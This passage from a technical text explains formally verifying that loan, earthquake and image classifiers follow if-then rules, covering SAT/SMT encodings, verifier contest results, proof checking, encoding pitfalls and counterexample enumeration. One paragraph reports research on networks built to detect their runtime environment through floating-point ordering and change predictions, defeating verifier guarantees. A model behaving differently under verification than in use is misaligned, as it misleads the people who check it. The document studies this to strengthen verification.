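The solver writes out a clause only to explain a conflict. When it checks Rule A, for example, that clause is ¬(I≥1) ∨ ¬(I≥2) ∨ ¬(P≥1) ∨ approve. An older solver, MiniSatCS, also handles counts directly, but its explanations can include unnecessary literals, which weaken the learned clauses.

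Yang and colleagues used a benchmark of 960 problems on networks of various sizes. Each problem asks whether flipping a limited number of input bits can change the network's output. For 125 of the problems, the answer is no. CaDiCaL, working from clauses, proved 77 of these within 500 seconds each. The new solver proved all 125 and was 26 times faster on average on the problems both proved. It was also twice as fast as MiniSatCS over all 960 problems. According to the paper, most earlier SAT-style methods can handle hundreds of neurons in a few layers, while direct counting can handle thousands of neurons. The new solver can also write proof logs.

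### Why real weights need arithmetic

In an ordinary network, a neuron might compute 0.37 × Income − 1.2 × Debt. No finite set of thresholds can capture this sum, so the verifier has to do arithmetic. The most common function applied to such a sum is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In each case, its output is a linear function of its inputs. Once the case for every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is linear, and standard methods can quickly find its lowest score over a box.

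A network with two ReLUs shows how this works. Income i and Debt d now run from 0 to 1, and the network approves if its score is above 0:

- h1 = ReLU(2i − d)
- h2 = ReLU(i − d)
- score = h1 − 2·h2 + 0.1

The rule to check is "if Income is at least 0.5, approve". In the premise region, 2i − d lies between 0 and 2, so h1 always equals 2i − d. But i − d lies between −0.5 and 1, so h2 can be in either case. A quick lower bound combines the smallest h1, which is 0, with the largest h2, which is 1, and gives −1.9. This doesn't settle the rule, because no applicant has both values at once. Splitting on h2 does:

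- If i ≥ d, the score is (2i − d) − 2(i − d) + 0.1 = d + 0.1, which is at least 0.1.
- If i < d, the score is 2i − d + 0.1, which is also at least 0.1 because i is at least 0.5 and d is at most 1.

The rule therefore holds. The corner shortcut for monotone classifiers would not have been enough, because the score rises with debt until d reaches i and then falls.

With n unsettled ReLUs, there can be up to 2^n combinations of cases. SMT-based verifiers such as Reluplex, which Gisolfi used for comparison, guess the cases as a SAT solver guesses variables and use an arithmetic procedure for the sums. Branch-and-bound verifiers first compute bounds for the whole box. If these don't settle the rule, they split on a ReLU or on the range of an input and compute bounds for each part, much as VoTE does for trees. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner,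 Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that branch-and-bound verifiers running on graphics processors came out ahead in the latest annual contest for network verifiers.

### Posing a rule to a network verifier

The contest's standard query format, VNN-LIB, describes a counterexample, just as a SAT query does. The engineer gives a range for every input and a condition on the scores. Suppose the loan network has separate scores for "approve", "refer" and "reject". The rule above then becomes two queries with the same box:

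| Query | Income | Debt | Condition on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | refer ≥ approve |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | reject ≥ approve |

The rule holds if both queries return UNSAT and fails if either returns a counterexample. VNN-LIB also allows a single query that joins the two conditions with "or", but separate queries show which wrong class causes the violation. Writing "≥" counts a tie as a violation. In some networks, such as those for the aircraft system ACAS Xu, the lowest score wins, so the inequalities must point the other way.

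If a feature takes only whole-number values, a verifier that accepts only ranges also checks the values in between. An UNSAT answer still proves the rule, but a counterexample with an Income of 2.5 on the toy scale does not correspond to a real person. The engineer can then fix Income at each permitted value in turn and repeat the query.

Some of the contest's if-then rules come from industry. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component, with rules that require the estimate to fall in an expected range when the sensor readings are in given ranges. This group of problems also covers monotonicity and small changes to recorded inputs. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in the group.

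### Rules that come from the network

An engineer can also extract rules from a trained network and then try to prove them, rather than start from an expert's rule. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that runs the network on a data set, records the values of the neurons in one layer, and trains a decision tree to predict the class from those values. Each path through the tree that ends in a single class becomes a candidate rule, such as "if neuron 3 is on and neuron 12 is off, the digit is 2", where "on" means a value above zero.

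For a given class, Prophecy takes the candidate that covers the most training examples and passes it to the verifier Marabou, with one query per wrong class. The queries limit each input variable and each neuron in the chosen layer to the range of values it takes in those examples. A proof therefore does not cover inputs outside these ranges, even if they match the neuron pattern.

Gopinath and colleagues used Marabou to prove a rule for the digit 5 in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The rule was based on 4,332 training images, and the proof took 15 seconds. But the rule constrains the last layer, whose ten neurons appear to be the scores for the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and every other score except the one for 9 to be at most 1,778.3, so eight of the nine queries, one for each other digit, are trivial.

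A rule for the digit 2 used on-off patterns in the layer before that, which has 32 neurons. Marabou ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3, and the whole attempt took 20 minutes. After a failed attempt, Prophecy shrinks the region, if necessary to a single known input. A proof for a single known input is certain to succeed but provides no new information.

Experts cannot easily judge rules about neurons, but such rules can help prove the rules that experts write. Once an engineer has proved that a neuron pattern in a middle layer always leads to "approve", they can prove a rule that requires approval by showing that every applicant who satisfies its premise produces that pattern. This second proof involves only the layers up to the middle one, and the engineer can reuse the first proof for other rules that require approval.

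Extracting rules is possible for much larger networks than proving them. The same paper applies Prophecy to CLIP, a large network that matches images with text, to predict when the network would classify pictures of cars and trucks correctly. The rule for correct answers held for 67% of the test images it covered, and the paper reports no proof of it.

### Network size and the width of the premise

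The strongest tool in the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows its results on six groups of problems that differ in network size and region width.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Region | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Every state of the system | 6 | 6 | 0 |
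| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| SAT problems written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | Every input from 0 to 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | Small changes to one image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | Small changes to one image | 0 | 36 | 9 |

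Verification tools have improved a lot since Reluplex, and three of them now solve all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. But the traffic-sign networks show that binarized weights do not make a large network easy to verify, at least for general-purpose tools.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but α,β-CROWN still proved all 18 VGG16 problems. A small change to one image leaves many ReLUs in the same case throughout the region, so the verifier does not have to split on them. A wide premise leaves more of them unsettled. For another group of problems in the contest, the designers rewrote networks to compute the same function with more unsettled ReLUs, which makes the same question harder to answer.

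SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that computes bounds without splitting. Ladner and colleagues' results suggest that it has more difficulty with wide regions than with narrow ones, though they do not compare the two directly. On image classifiers with 575,000 to 1.1 million parameters, it proved 21 of the 25 problems that the best tools could prove. On the tiny control networks, where the region is the whole state space, it proved none of the six. Part of the gap may come from training, since two thirds of the image classifiers were trained in a way intended to make verification easier.

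Training a network to withstand small input changes can also offset the added difficulty of checking a wider region. Among classifiers of the same design, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6% of test images for networks trained and checked at changes of 2/255 per pixel, and on 1.3% for networks trained and checked at 8/255. But the networks trained at 8/255 had an ordinary accuracy of 57%, compared with 84% for those trained at 2/255.

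Networks with few inputs are easier to verify because the verifier can split the input ranges into smaller boxes. Halving the ranges of five features gives 32 boxes, while halving those of 100 features gives about 10^30. The SAT problems in the table show that networks with up to 100 free inputs can still be manageable, but those networks have only one hidden layer. A loan network with a dozen features and a few thousand parameters is similar to the networks in the first three rows, so an engineer has a reasonable chance of proving or refuting even a broad rule. The contest offers no comparable evidence for image classifiers with thousands of inputs, and experts can rarely express a requirement as ranges of pixel values anyway.

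For a broad rule, it makes sense to search for a counterexample before attempting a proof. SuperSimple found all six violations in the control networks, and across the main track it found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. If the search finds nothing and the proof times out, the engineer can split the premise at a threshold, for example into incomes below and above 0.75, and check each part separately. Each part that returns UNSAT is a narrower rule that the network provably follows.

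## What an UNSAT answer proves

An UNSAT answer means that no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula given to the solver. The bank can conclude from this that the classifier it runs every day follows the rule only if the solver is correct, the formula matches that classifier, and the formula covers the real inputs.

### Two refutations of Rule A

Under order encoding, the solver checks Rule A without guessing, because the premise clauses I≥2 and P≥1 contradict the "reject" clause ¬(I≥2) ∨ ¬(P≥1). These three clauses are enough to prove the whole formula unsatisfiable, since adding more clauses cannot make them satisfiable.

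Under value encoding, where the solver has to begin with a guess, the contradiction involves nine clauses:

1. (I=2) ∨ (I=3)
2. (P=1) ∨ (P=2)
3. (I=0) ∨ (I=1) ∨ (P=0)
4. ¬(I=0) ∨ ¬(I=2)
5. ¬(I=0) ∨ ¬(I=3)
6. ¬(I=1) ∨ ¬(I=2)
7. ¬(I=1) ∨ ¬(I=3)
8. ¬(P=0) ∨ ¬(P=1)
9. ¬(P=0) ∨ ¬(P=2)

Clause 3 lists three ways to reject an applicant, and the refutation eliminates them one at a time until only the empty clause is left. This clause has no literals, so it can never be true.

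| Step | New clause | Clauses used | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ¬(P=0) | 8, 9, 2 | A PaymentHistory of 0 is neither 1 nor 2, which contradicts clause 2 |
| 11 | ¬(I=0) | 4, 5, 1 | An Income of 0 is neither 2 nor 3, which contradicts clause 1 |
| 12 | Empty | 10, 11, 3, 6, 7, 1 | Only Income 1 remains, which also contradicts clause 1 |

### Proof logs and independent checkers

An engineer can confirm a SAT answer by running the counterexample through the classifier, but an UNSAT answer comes with no input to run. Solvers do make mistakes, which Bjørner, Heule and colleagues call the field's "dirty little secret" in *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning*. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote formally verified proof checkers. Tests against these checkers and other tools exposed several solvers that return UNSAT for satisfiable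 problems. One was Z3, the SMT solver that Kumar used for his earthquake classifiers. Z3's faults involve finite sets and, under unusual settings, division of whole numbers, neither of which appears in Kumar's queries.

The remedy is for the solver to log a proof that another program can check. Apart from notation, the first three columns of the table above are a proof in the LRAT format. To check a step, the program assumes that every literal of the new clause is false and goes through the listed clauses in order. Each clause except the last must force one more literal to be true, and the last must have only false literals. The checker can be a small program because it doesn't need to search.

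The older DRAT format lists the new clauses but not the earlier clauses that justify them. This makes DRAT easy for solvers to write but slower to check. Both formats also allow some clauses that do not follow from the formula, as long as adding them cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced LRAT as part of a two-stage check. A fast, unverified program reads the DRAT proof and adds the missing references, and then a checker that has been mathematically proved correct validates the result against the original formula. Bugs in the first program can't produce a false guarantee, because the checker validates everything that program writes. The solver CaDiCaL can now write LRAT directly. *Happy Ending* (2024), which settles a problem about hexagons among points in the plane, fed CaDiCaL's proof to a verified checker while the solver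 was still running.

Proofs can be very large. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, solved the hexagon problem again and checked 174 terabytes of proof without storing it. But a proof grows with the solver's running time, so a rule check that takes a few seconds produces a far smaller one.

A checked proof shows that the solver's answer for this formula is right, even if the solver has bugs that affect other formulas. As Bjørner and colleagues point out, the check also catches errors from a faulty compiler or hardware. But the checker has to be sound. Philipp found that lrat-check, a widely used checker without a correctness proof, accepts an empty clause with no justification. It therefore accepts a refutation of (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y), even though setting y to true satisfies the formula.

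In their loan study, Stepka and colleagues obtained 17 UNSAT answers with the solver MiniSat, and they report no proof logs. For Bayesian networks, an engineer can also check an UNSAT answer independently by searching the decision diagram for a path to the wrong class, which should give the same result.

The solver that Yang and colleagues built for binarized networks treats each neuron as a count rather than a set of clauses, so standard proof formats do not suit it. They added a proof step that contains a clause and a reference to the neuron that implies it. For the loan neuron in the previous section, one such clause is ¬(I≥1) ∨ ¬(I≥2) ∨ ¬(P≥1) ∨ approve. The checker sets the three inputs to true and "approve" to false, counts three true inputs, and finds that the neuron must approve, which is a contradiction.

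The verified checker confirmed 124 of the new solver's 125 UNSAT answers within the 500-second limit. RoundingSat, a solver that works with linear inequalities, answered 123 of the same problems, but its proof checker confirmed only 67 of those answers in time. The checks also exposed a bug in how the new solver handles neurons, one that ordinary testing reportedly would not easily have found.

Proof checking is less developed for other kinds of verifier. In 2025, Yang and colleagues knew of no fully verified proof checker for the usual neural network verifiers, and noted that tools in the annual contest had repeatedly given wrong answers. Philipp's new checkers for SMT solvers cover linear arithmetic, but they accept only the kind of query that one program verifier produces.

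### A valid proof of the wrong formula

A proof can be valid but for the wrong problem. Philipp describes an SMT solver, Sundance, that ignores commands to withdraw earlier assumptions. It merges everything in a script into one problem and writes a valid proof that the merged problem has no solution.

A solver that keeps a withdrawn premise in force could easily mislead someone who checks several rules in one session. Suppose a script checks Rule A, withdraws its premise and then checks Rule B. The solver would return UNSAT for Rule B even though the toy classifier breaks that rule, because Rule A's premise would still apply. A verified checker would accept the proof if it read the formula with both premises. Writing a separate formula file for each rule and checking each proof against its own file avoids the problem.

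The formula in the file may also be wrong. Szeider warns of "a true theorem about the wrong formula" and recommends writing the encoding inside a proof assistant, where one can prove that UNSAT implies the intended statement. For a classifier, that proof would need an exact description of the deployed program, including its arithmetic. Testing the encoding is easier but gives less certainty.

### Whether the formula matches the classifier

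A faithful encoding gives the same class as the deployed classifier on every input. If the formula allows everything the classifier can do and more, UNSAT still means that the rule holds, and the only drawback is an occasional false counterexample. Leaving out something the classifier can do is dangerous, because the solver may then return UNSAT even though the classifier breaks the rule.

An UNSAT answer may be wrong about the deployed classifier if the formula counts ties as approvals but the classifier rejects them. Counting every tie as a violation avoids this problem, because the proof then holds however the classifier settles ties.

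If the formula omits the classifier's base score, the effect on the proof depends on the score's sign. Kumar's two-tree example predicts ground movement when the total is positive, and its total is −0.4 or −0.25 at sites that have deep groundwater and are at least a kilometre from a free face. A formula without a base score therefore proves that the classifier never predicts movement at those sites. If the deployed classifier had a base score of 0.3, the second total would be 0.05 and the conclusion would be wrong. A negative base score would only lower the totals, so the conclusion would still be correct.

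Rounding causes subtler errors. The first tree in that example tests whether the strength of the shaking is below 0.42, which XGBoost's 32-bit format stores as about 0.419999987. A measured value of 0.41999999 rounds to the same number, so XGBoost does not treat it as below 0.42, while a solver with exact arithmetic does.

Suppose the classifier were this tree alone, and a rule forbade predicting movement where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres and shaking is below 0.42. The exact formula gives −0.1 everywhere the rule applies, so the solver returns UNSAT. But for a shaking of 0.41999999, the deployed tree gives 0.05 and predicts movement, which breaks the rule.

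Kumar rounds thresholds and inputs so that the solver's comparisons match XGBoost's, but the totals can still differ because XGBoost rounds its running total after each addition, while the solver adds exactly. If the running total of 100 trees never exceeds 5 in absolute value, the accumulated error is at most about 100 × 5 × 2^−24, or 0.00003. As with rounded weights, the engineer can leave a margin by having the solver search for a total above −0.0001 instead of above 0.

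The order of the calculation matters too. According to *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, the verifier VoTE uses 32-bit numbers, as the libraries it supports do, and adds the trees' outputs before dividing by the number of trees. A library that divides each output first may get a slightly different average, which can change the class of an input close to the boundary.

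Neural networks perform many more additions, often in parallel and in an order that can vary between runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example where the order changes the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. They built networks that use such differences to detect where they are running and change their predictions. Every verifier they tested gave guarantees that failed when these networks were in use. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain a mechanism like this, but a network from an untrusted supplier might. Even without such a mechanism, a proof about exact arithmetic is weak evidence where two scores are nearly equal. Binarized networks largely avoid the problem because their neurons only count.

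To test an encoding, an engineer can set every feature to its value in a known input and solve the formula once for each class. The answer should be SAT for the class that the deployed classifier returns and UNSAT for every other class. The most useful test inputs lie on a threshold, just to either side of it, or at a tie, because most encoding mistakes show up there. For the toy classifier, the engineer can test all 36 applicants.

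Testing on random records checks much less. One of Kumar's classifiers is an explainable boosting machine, which adds up values from lookup tables for single features and pairs of features. He compared its formula with the classifier on 20 test records, and the totals agreed to within 10^−12, which is good evidence that the formula isn't missing a constant. But each record uses one entry from each of ten tables, so the test covered at most 200 entries, while the formula has roughly 26,000 branches. Kumar also ran every counterexample through the actual classifier. This is a sound check on SAT answers, but it cannot reveal a counterexample that the formula wrongly excludes.

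### Inputs outside the formula

Most formulas limit each feature to a range, and an UNSAT answer covers only the inputs within those limits. Kumar's bounds include 7,289 of the 7,291 sites in his data. They leave out one site with an unusually steep slope and one where the shaking was slightly below the lower limit of 0.33 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A future earthquake could exceed the upper limit of 0.57 g.

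For trees, a proof often also holds for inputs outside the bounds. If every threshold in the trees and in the rule lies strictly inside the bounds, a value beyond a bound gives the same result as the bound itself on every test, so it gets the same class. An engineer can check this condition by listing the thresholds. A neural network's scores can keep changing outside the bounds, so its operator has to reject such inputs or send them to a person.

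Preprocessing can also cause a proved rule to fail in the deployed system. Suppose the bank's experts think Income level 2 starts at 50,000, but the program that sorts incomes into levels puts exactly 50,000 in level 1. Someone with that income, a PaymentHistory of 1 and a Debt of 1 meets the conditions of Rule A as the experts understand it, but the classifier receives an Income of 1 and rejects the application. The proof of Rule A is still correct, because it covers only the levels the classifier receives and not how incomes are sorted into them.

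XGBoost sends a missing value down a default branch that it chose during training, but a formula that gives every feature a number cannot represent this case. If the deployed system accepts incomplete records, the encoding needs an extra literal for "missing", and the expert has to decide whether a record with no income value meets "Income is at least 2".

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues observe in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that few verification methods cover the whole process, including data preparation. An engineer can encode simple preprocessing, such as sorting numbers into levels, together with the classifier. For more complicated preprocessing, the agreement test should start from raw records, not the prepared features.

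### Vacuous adherence

A rule can also hold because no permitted input meets its premise. Kumar varied the groundwater threshold in his first rule from 3 to 6 metres, and the unconstrained XGBoost classifier broke every version. If he had tried 7 metres, the solver would have returned UNSAT for any classifier, because his bounds stop at 6.05 metres.

This is vacuous adherence, and the test for it is to solve the premise and the limits on the inputs without the class condition. Adding the other parts of the query in stages separates three possible reasons for an UNSAT answer:

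| Parts of the formula | Meaning of UNSAT |
|---|---|
| Premise and input limits | The rule is vacuous |
| The same, plus the classifier | The encoding is wrong, because some permitted input gets no class |
| The same, plus a class other than c | The classifier follows the rule, provided both earlier queries returned SAT |

The first query doesn't need the classifier and is usually very quick. If the answer is SAT, the solver also returns an input that meets the premise, which the expert can inspect to see whether the rule covers the intended cases.

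A proof can constrain the classifier even when hardly any training data meets the rule's premise. Only one training observation meets the premise of Kumar's narrowest rule, which concerns flat ground, but a proof of that rule would apply to the many possible sites that also meet it.

### Which conditions the proof needed

A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a set of clauses from the formula that has no satisfying assignment but would have one if any clause were removed. For Rule A under order encoding, the three clauses in the first refutation form such a subset, which includes both conditions of the premise.

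If a condition is not in the subset, the rule holds without it. Suppose the expert's rule had required approval when Income is at least 2, PaymentHistory is at least 1 and Debt is at most 1. The same three clauses make this query unsatisfiable, so the condition on Debt is unnecessary and the classifier follows the stronger Rule A.

The subset can also show that a threshold is stricter than necessary. For the rule "if Income is at least 3 and PaymentHistory is at least 1, approve", the subset contains the ordering clause ¬(I≥3) ∨ (I≥2). The proof uses I≥3 only to obtain I≥2, so the engineer can lower the Income threshold to 2.

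A formula may have several minimal subsets. If the premise requires Income of at least 2, PaymentHistory of at least 1 and no debt, any two of these are enough for approval. Each pair gives a different stronger rule, and an expert may find one more surprising than the others.

Many solvers can report a set of clauses or assertions that a refutation used, often called an unsatisfiable core. SMT-COMP, the annual contest for SMT solvers, has a separate track for unsatisfiable cores. A core may contain more than it needs, but the engineer can shrink it by removing one premise condition at a time, solving again, and restoring the condition only if the answer becomes SAT. Kumar uses the same procedure to find which features of a single site are enough to determine its predicted class.

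For a rule with seven conditions, such as rule 0 in the loan study, this takes at most seven more queries. BN4, the network that did best in that study, follows rule 0. These queries would show which of the seven conditions its decision depends on.

### A timeout is not a proof

If the solver reaches its time limit, it has not determined whether the rule holds, so the SAT Competition's *Output Format* includes a third answer, "unknown", alongside "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable". A script that reports a pass whenever it receives no counterexample treats "unknown" as "unsatisfiable".

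In one of Kumar's queries, the solver took 1,331 seconds, about 22 minutes, to find that the unconstrained explainable boosting machine broke his rule for sites with weak shaking far from a free face. With a 20-minute limit, a script that counts a timeout as a pass would have passed this classifier despite the violation. Requiring a checked proof for every pass prevents this, because the log of an interrupted run does not reach the empty clause.

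### Adherence and correctness

Even a checked proof from a faithful encoding does not show that the classifier is accurate. A classifier that always predicted "no movement" would follow all four of Kumar's rules, but it would be right for about 58% of the sites in his data, because the rest moved in the earthquake.

The proof also does not show that the rule is right. Kumar chose the threshold of 2.5 kilometres because it exceeds the farthest distance from a free face at which ground movement was recorded in Christchurch, and he says engineers elsewhere should set their own. If the ground in another city can move at greater distances, a classifier proven to follow the rule could still be wrong about some sites there.

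## Finding, enumerating and counting counterexamples

A SAT answer shows that the classifier breaks the rule for at least one input, but not for how many. The counterexample may be a single odd applicant or one of millions, and a bank would respond differently in each case. An engineer can find out by running the solver repeatedly until no new counterexamples remain, or by counting them without listing them.

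### Reading an input from the solver's answer

Under order encoding, each feature's value is the highest threshold whose literal is true, or the feature's lowest value if none is. The solver's earlier answer for Rule B, with only I≥1, D≥1 and D≥2 true, therefore describes an applicant with Income 1, PaymentHistory 0 and Debt 2. Under value encoding, the one true literal for each feature gives its value.

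The engineer then runs this applicant through the deployed classifier. All three trees vote to reject, so the violation is real. If the classifier had approved the applicant, the encoding would not be faithful, and the engineer would have to find the mistake before trusting any other answer, including UNSAT answers. An encoding with a deliberate margin for rounding is an exception, because the margin can produce occasional false alarms.

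When features are real numbers, a tree ensemble gives the same output throughout a box of inputs. Gisolfi finds this box by intersecting the ranges allowed by the tests on the active path through each tree. He ignores thresholds on inactive branches, so the box can be larger than a single cell between neighbouring thresholds. He then restricts it to the limits in the query. In one example, he asked whether a forest of six trees could produce a tied vote. The solver found a 3–3 tie for every input with X1 between 0.057 and 0.201 and X2 between −2.100 and −1.502. A sensible check on such a box is to run the classifier on its midpoint and on points close to its edges, where rounding errors would show up.

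### The enumeration loop

To find all the counterexamples, the engineer repeats four steps:

1. Solve the formula, and stop if the answer is UNSAT.
2. Read the counterexample and confirm it on the deployed classifier.
3. Record it.
4. Add a blocking clause, which rules out this counterexample, and return to step 1.

For the applicant above, the blocking clause under value encoding is

¬(I=1) ∨ ¬(P=0) ∨ ¬(D=2)

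and under order encoding it is

¬(I≥1) ∨ (I≥2) ∨ (P≥1) ∨ ¬(D≥2).

To list the counterexamples, the engineer records each applicant the solver finds, adds a blocking clause that is true of every applicant except that one, and calls the solver again. The solver can keep its learned clauses between calls, because a clause that follows from a formula still follows when more clauses are added. The loop ends when the solver returns UNSAT, which proves that the list is complete, provided that the blocking clauses exclude only what the engineer has recorded.

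Rule B has 11 counterexamples among the 27 applicants in its premise region. Blocking them one at a time takes 12 solver calls, 11 that return SAT and a final one that returns UNSAT.

The loop is shorter if each clause blocks a whole combination of active leaves. Everyone who reaches the same leaf in every tree gets the same votes, so if one of them is a counterexample, all the others in the premise region are too. Each toy tree has two leaves, one for each vote, and four combinations lead to a rejection:

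| Trees that vote to approve | Applicants in Rule B's premise region | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None | Income 1, PaymentHistory 0, Debt 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Income only | Income 2 or 3, PaymentHistory 0, Debt 1 or 2 | 4 |
| PaymentHistory only | Income 1, PaymentHistory 1 or 2, Debt 1 or 2 | 4 |
| Debt only | Income 1, PaymentHistory 0, Debt 0 | 1 |

This takes five calls. Each applicant reaches only one combination of leaves, so the four boxes do not overlap and their sizes add up to 11.

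### Which literals a blocking clause can use

A blocking clause has to exclude the current counterexample completely, without excluding any that the engineer has not recorded. A clause that mentions only the input features does this. If the clause also mentions auxiliary literals, the solver may return the same input again with different values for them.

Suppose a rule requires approval if Income is at least 1 or PaymentHistory is at least 1, and the engineer writes its premise with helper variables a and b:

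- ¬a ∨ (I≥1)
- ¬b ∨ (P≥1)
- a ∨ b

An applicant with Income 1, PaymentHistory 1 and Debt 1 is a counterexample that meets both conditions. For this applicant, the formula is satisfied when a is true, when b is true, or when both are. If the engineer blocks each whole assignment, including a and b, the solver can return the same applicant three times, and the count will be too high.

The opposite mistake is to block too much. After finding the applicant with Income 1, PaymentHistory 0 and Debt 2, an engineer might block only the literal for "the income tree votes to reject". This would exclude all seven counterexamples with Income 1 when the engineer had recorded only one.

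Clauses that exclude counterexamples can safely use leaf literals in Gisolfi's encoding, because the encoding defines each node in both directions. The input therefore determines which leaves are active, and a clause that excludes a full combination of active leaves excludes exactly the inputs that reach those leaves.

However, two-way definitions make it harder for a solver to cover many inputs with one assignment. An assignment that makes the formula true with K variables unset covers 2^K complete assignments. Masina, Spallitta and Sebastiani (2023) show in *On CNF Conversion for SAT and SMT Enumeration* that the Tseitin transformation makes such partial assignments harder to find, because the solver must also satisfy the definition of every auxiliary variable.

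For example, a two-way definition of the debt tree's vote, v3, makes v3 true exactly when Debt is 0, so the solver cannot leave Debt unassigned. For a query about rejection, the one-way clause (D≥1) ∨ v3 is enough. It requires an approving vote when there is no debt and allows one otherwise. For an applicant with Income 1 and PaymentHistory 0, the solver can then set v3 to true and leave Debt unassigned, since one approving vote does not prevent rejection. This single assignment covers all three levels of debt. But v3 no longer shows the tree's actual vote, so the blocking clause must leave it out.

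One-way definitions only partly solve the problem if some parts of the formula occur both with and without a negation. Masina and colleagues therefore first rewrite the formula so that only individual variables are negated. In their experiments, this reduced the number of assignments and the running time, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

### Widening a counterexample to a box

Leaf combinations can divide the counterexamples more finely than necessary. The classifier rejects everyone with Income 1 and PaymentHistory 0, but the table above splits these applicants between two rows because the debt tree votes differently. Widening avoids this by growing a box around each counterexample until it cannot grow any further:

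1. Start with a box that contains only the counterexample.
2. Extend the range of one feature by one value, without leaving the premise region.
3. Ask the solver whether the classifier gives the required class c to any input in the larger box.
4. If the answer is UNSAT, keep the extension and try the next value. If it is SAT, undo the extension and stop in that direction.
5. Do the same for every direction of every feature.

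The query in step 3 looks for an input in the box that gets the class the rule requires, rather than a wrong class, because the engineer wants to prove that every input in the box is a counterexample. One pass over the features is enough, since an approved applicant who prevents the box from being extended along one feature would still prevent it after the box had grown along others.

For the applicant with Income 1, PaymentHistory 0 and Debt 2, widening goes as follows:

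| Extension | Approved applicant in the larger box | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income up to 2 | None | Keep |
| Income up to 3 | None | Keep |
| PaymentHistory up to 1 | Income 2, PaymentHistory 1, Debt 2 | Undo |
| Debt down to 1 | None | Keep |
| Debt down to 0 | Income 2, PaymentHistory 0, Debt 0 | Undo |

The engineer blocks the resulting box and solves again. The solver might now return an applicant with Income 1, PaymentHistory 2 and Debt 1, whose box grows to include any PaymentHistory and a Debt of 1 or 2. Only one counterexample is then left, with Income 1, PaymentHistory 0 and Debt 0, and its box grows to include any Debt. The fourth call returns UNSAT. This is the full solution for Rule B:

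| Counterexample box | Applicants | Blocking clause |
|---|---|---|
| Income 1 to 3, PaymentHistory 0, Debt 1 or 2 | 6 | ¬(I≥1) ∨ (P≥1) ∨ ¬(D≥1) |
| Income 1, any PaymentHistory, Debt 1 or 2 | 6 | ¬(I≥1) ∨ (I≥2) ∨ ¬(D≥1) |
| Income 1, PaymentHistory 0, any Debt | 3 | ¬(I≥1) ∨ (I≥2) ∨ (P≥1) |

The sizes add up to 15, not 11, because the boxes overlap. The two applicants with Income 1, PaymentHistory 0 and Debt 1 or 2 are in all three. To correct for this, the engineer adds the sizes of the boxes, subtracts the overlap of each pair, and adds back the overlap of all three:

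6 + 6 + 3 − 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 11.

The order in which the engineer extends the features affects which box the loop finds first. From the same applicant, extending PaymentHistory first gives the box with any PaymentHistory, and extending Debt first gives the box with any Debt. For Rule B, every order ends with the same three boxes because each contains an applicant outside the other two. For other rules, the order can change how many boxes the loop produces.

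The four calls do not include the 14 queries made while widening, so widening makes the toy problem slower overall. It saves time when boxes contain thousands of inputs. Because the toy classifier is monotone, the engineer could replace each widening query with a single evaluation at the corner of the box most favourable to the applicant.

Boxes are easier for an expert to judge than a list of applicants, even when the boxes take longer to find. For example, the box with six applicants and PaymentHistory 0 means the classifier rejects anyone with the worst payment record and some debt, whatever their income. The two counterexamples from the loan study of Bayesian networks are also boxes, because each leaves some features free.

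The procedure resembles the one that Izza and colleagues use to widen explanations of individual decisions. The engineer has to choose a step size for real-valued features. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) points out that a large step can overshoot the point where the class changes, and the method then rejects the whole step and leaves the range too narrow. Small steps need many queries. The paper instead uses optimisation to find the nearest value at which the class changes and stops just short of it.

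For tree ensembles, an engineer can avoid the problem by stepping from one threshold to the next. Binary search makes this faster, because if a range extended to some threshold includes an input of class c, extending it further will too. About seven queries are enough to find the limit among 100 thresholds.

### Violation ranges as input filters

A list of boxes can also protect a system whose classifier breaks a rule. Before each prediction, a filter checks whether the input lies in one of the boxes and, if so, rejects it or passes it to other software. *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model ...* (Sato, Kuruma and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for building such filters for tree ensembles.

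Their method also starts from one counterexample and grows a box around it, but uses a looser test. At each step, the SMT solver Z3 searches the slab just outside one side of the box. If the slab contains at least one counterexample, the method adds the whole slab to the box. When no side can grow any further, the method excludes the box and looks for counterexamples elsewhere, until none remain. Together, the resulting boxes, or violation ranges, contain every counterexample, but they usually also contain inputs that follow the rule.

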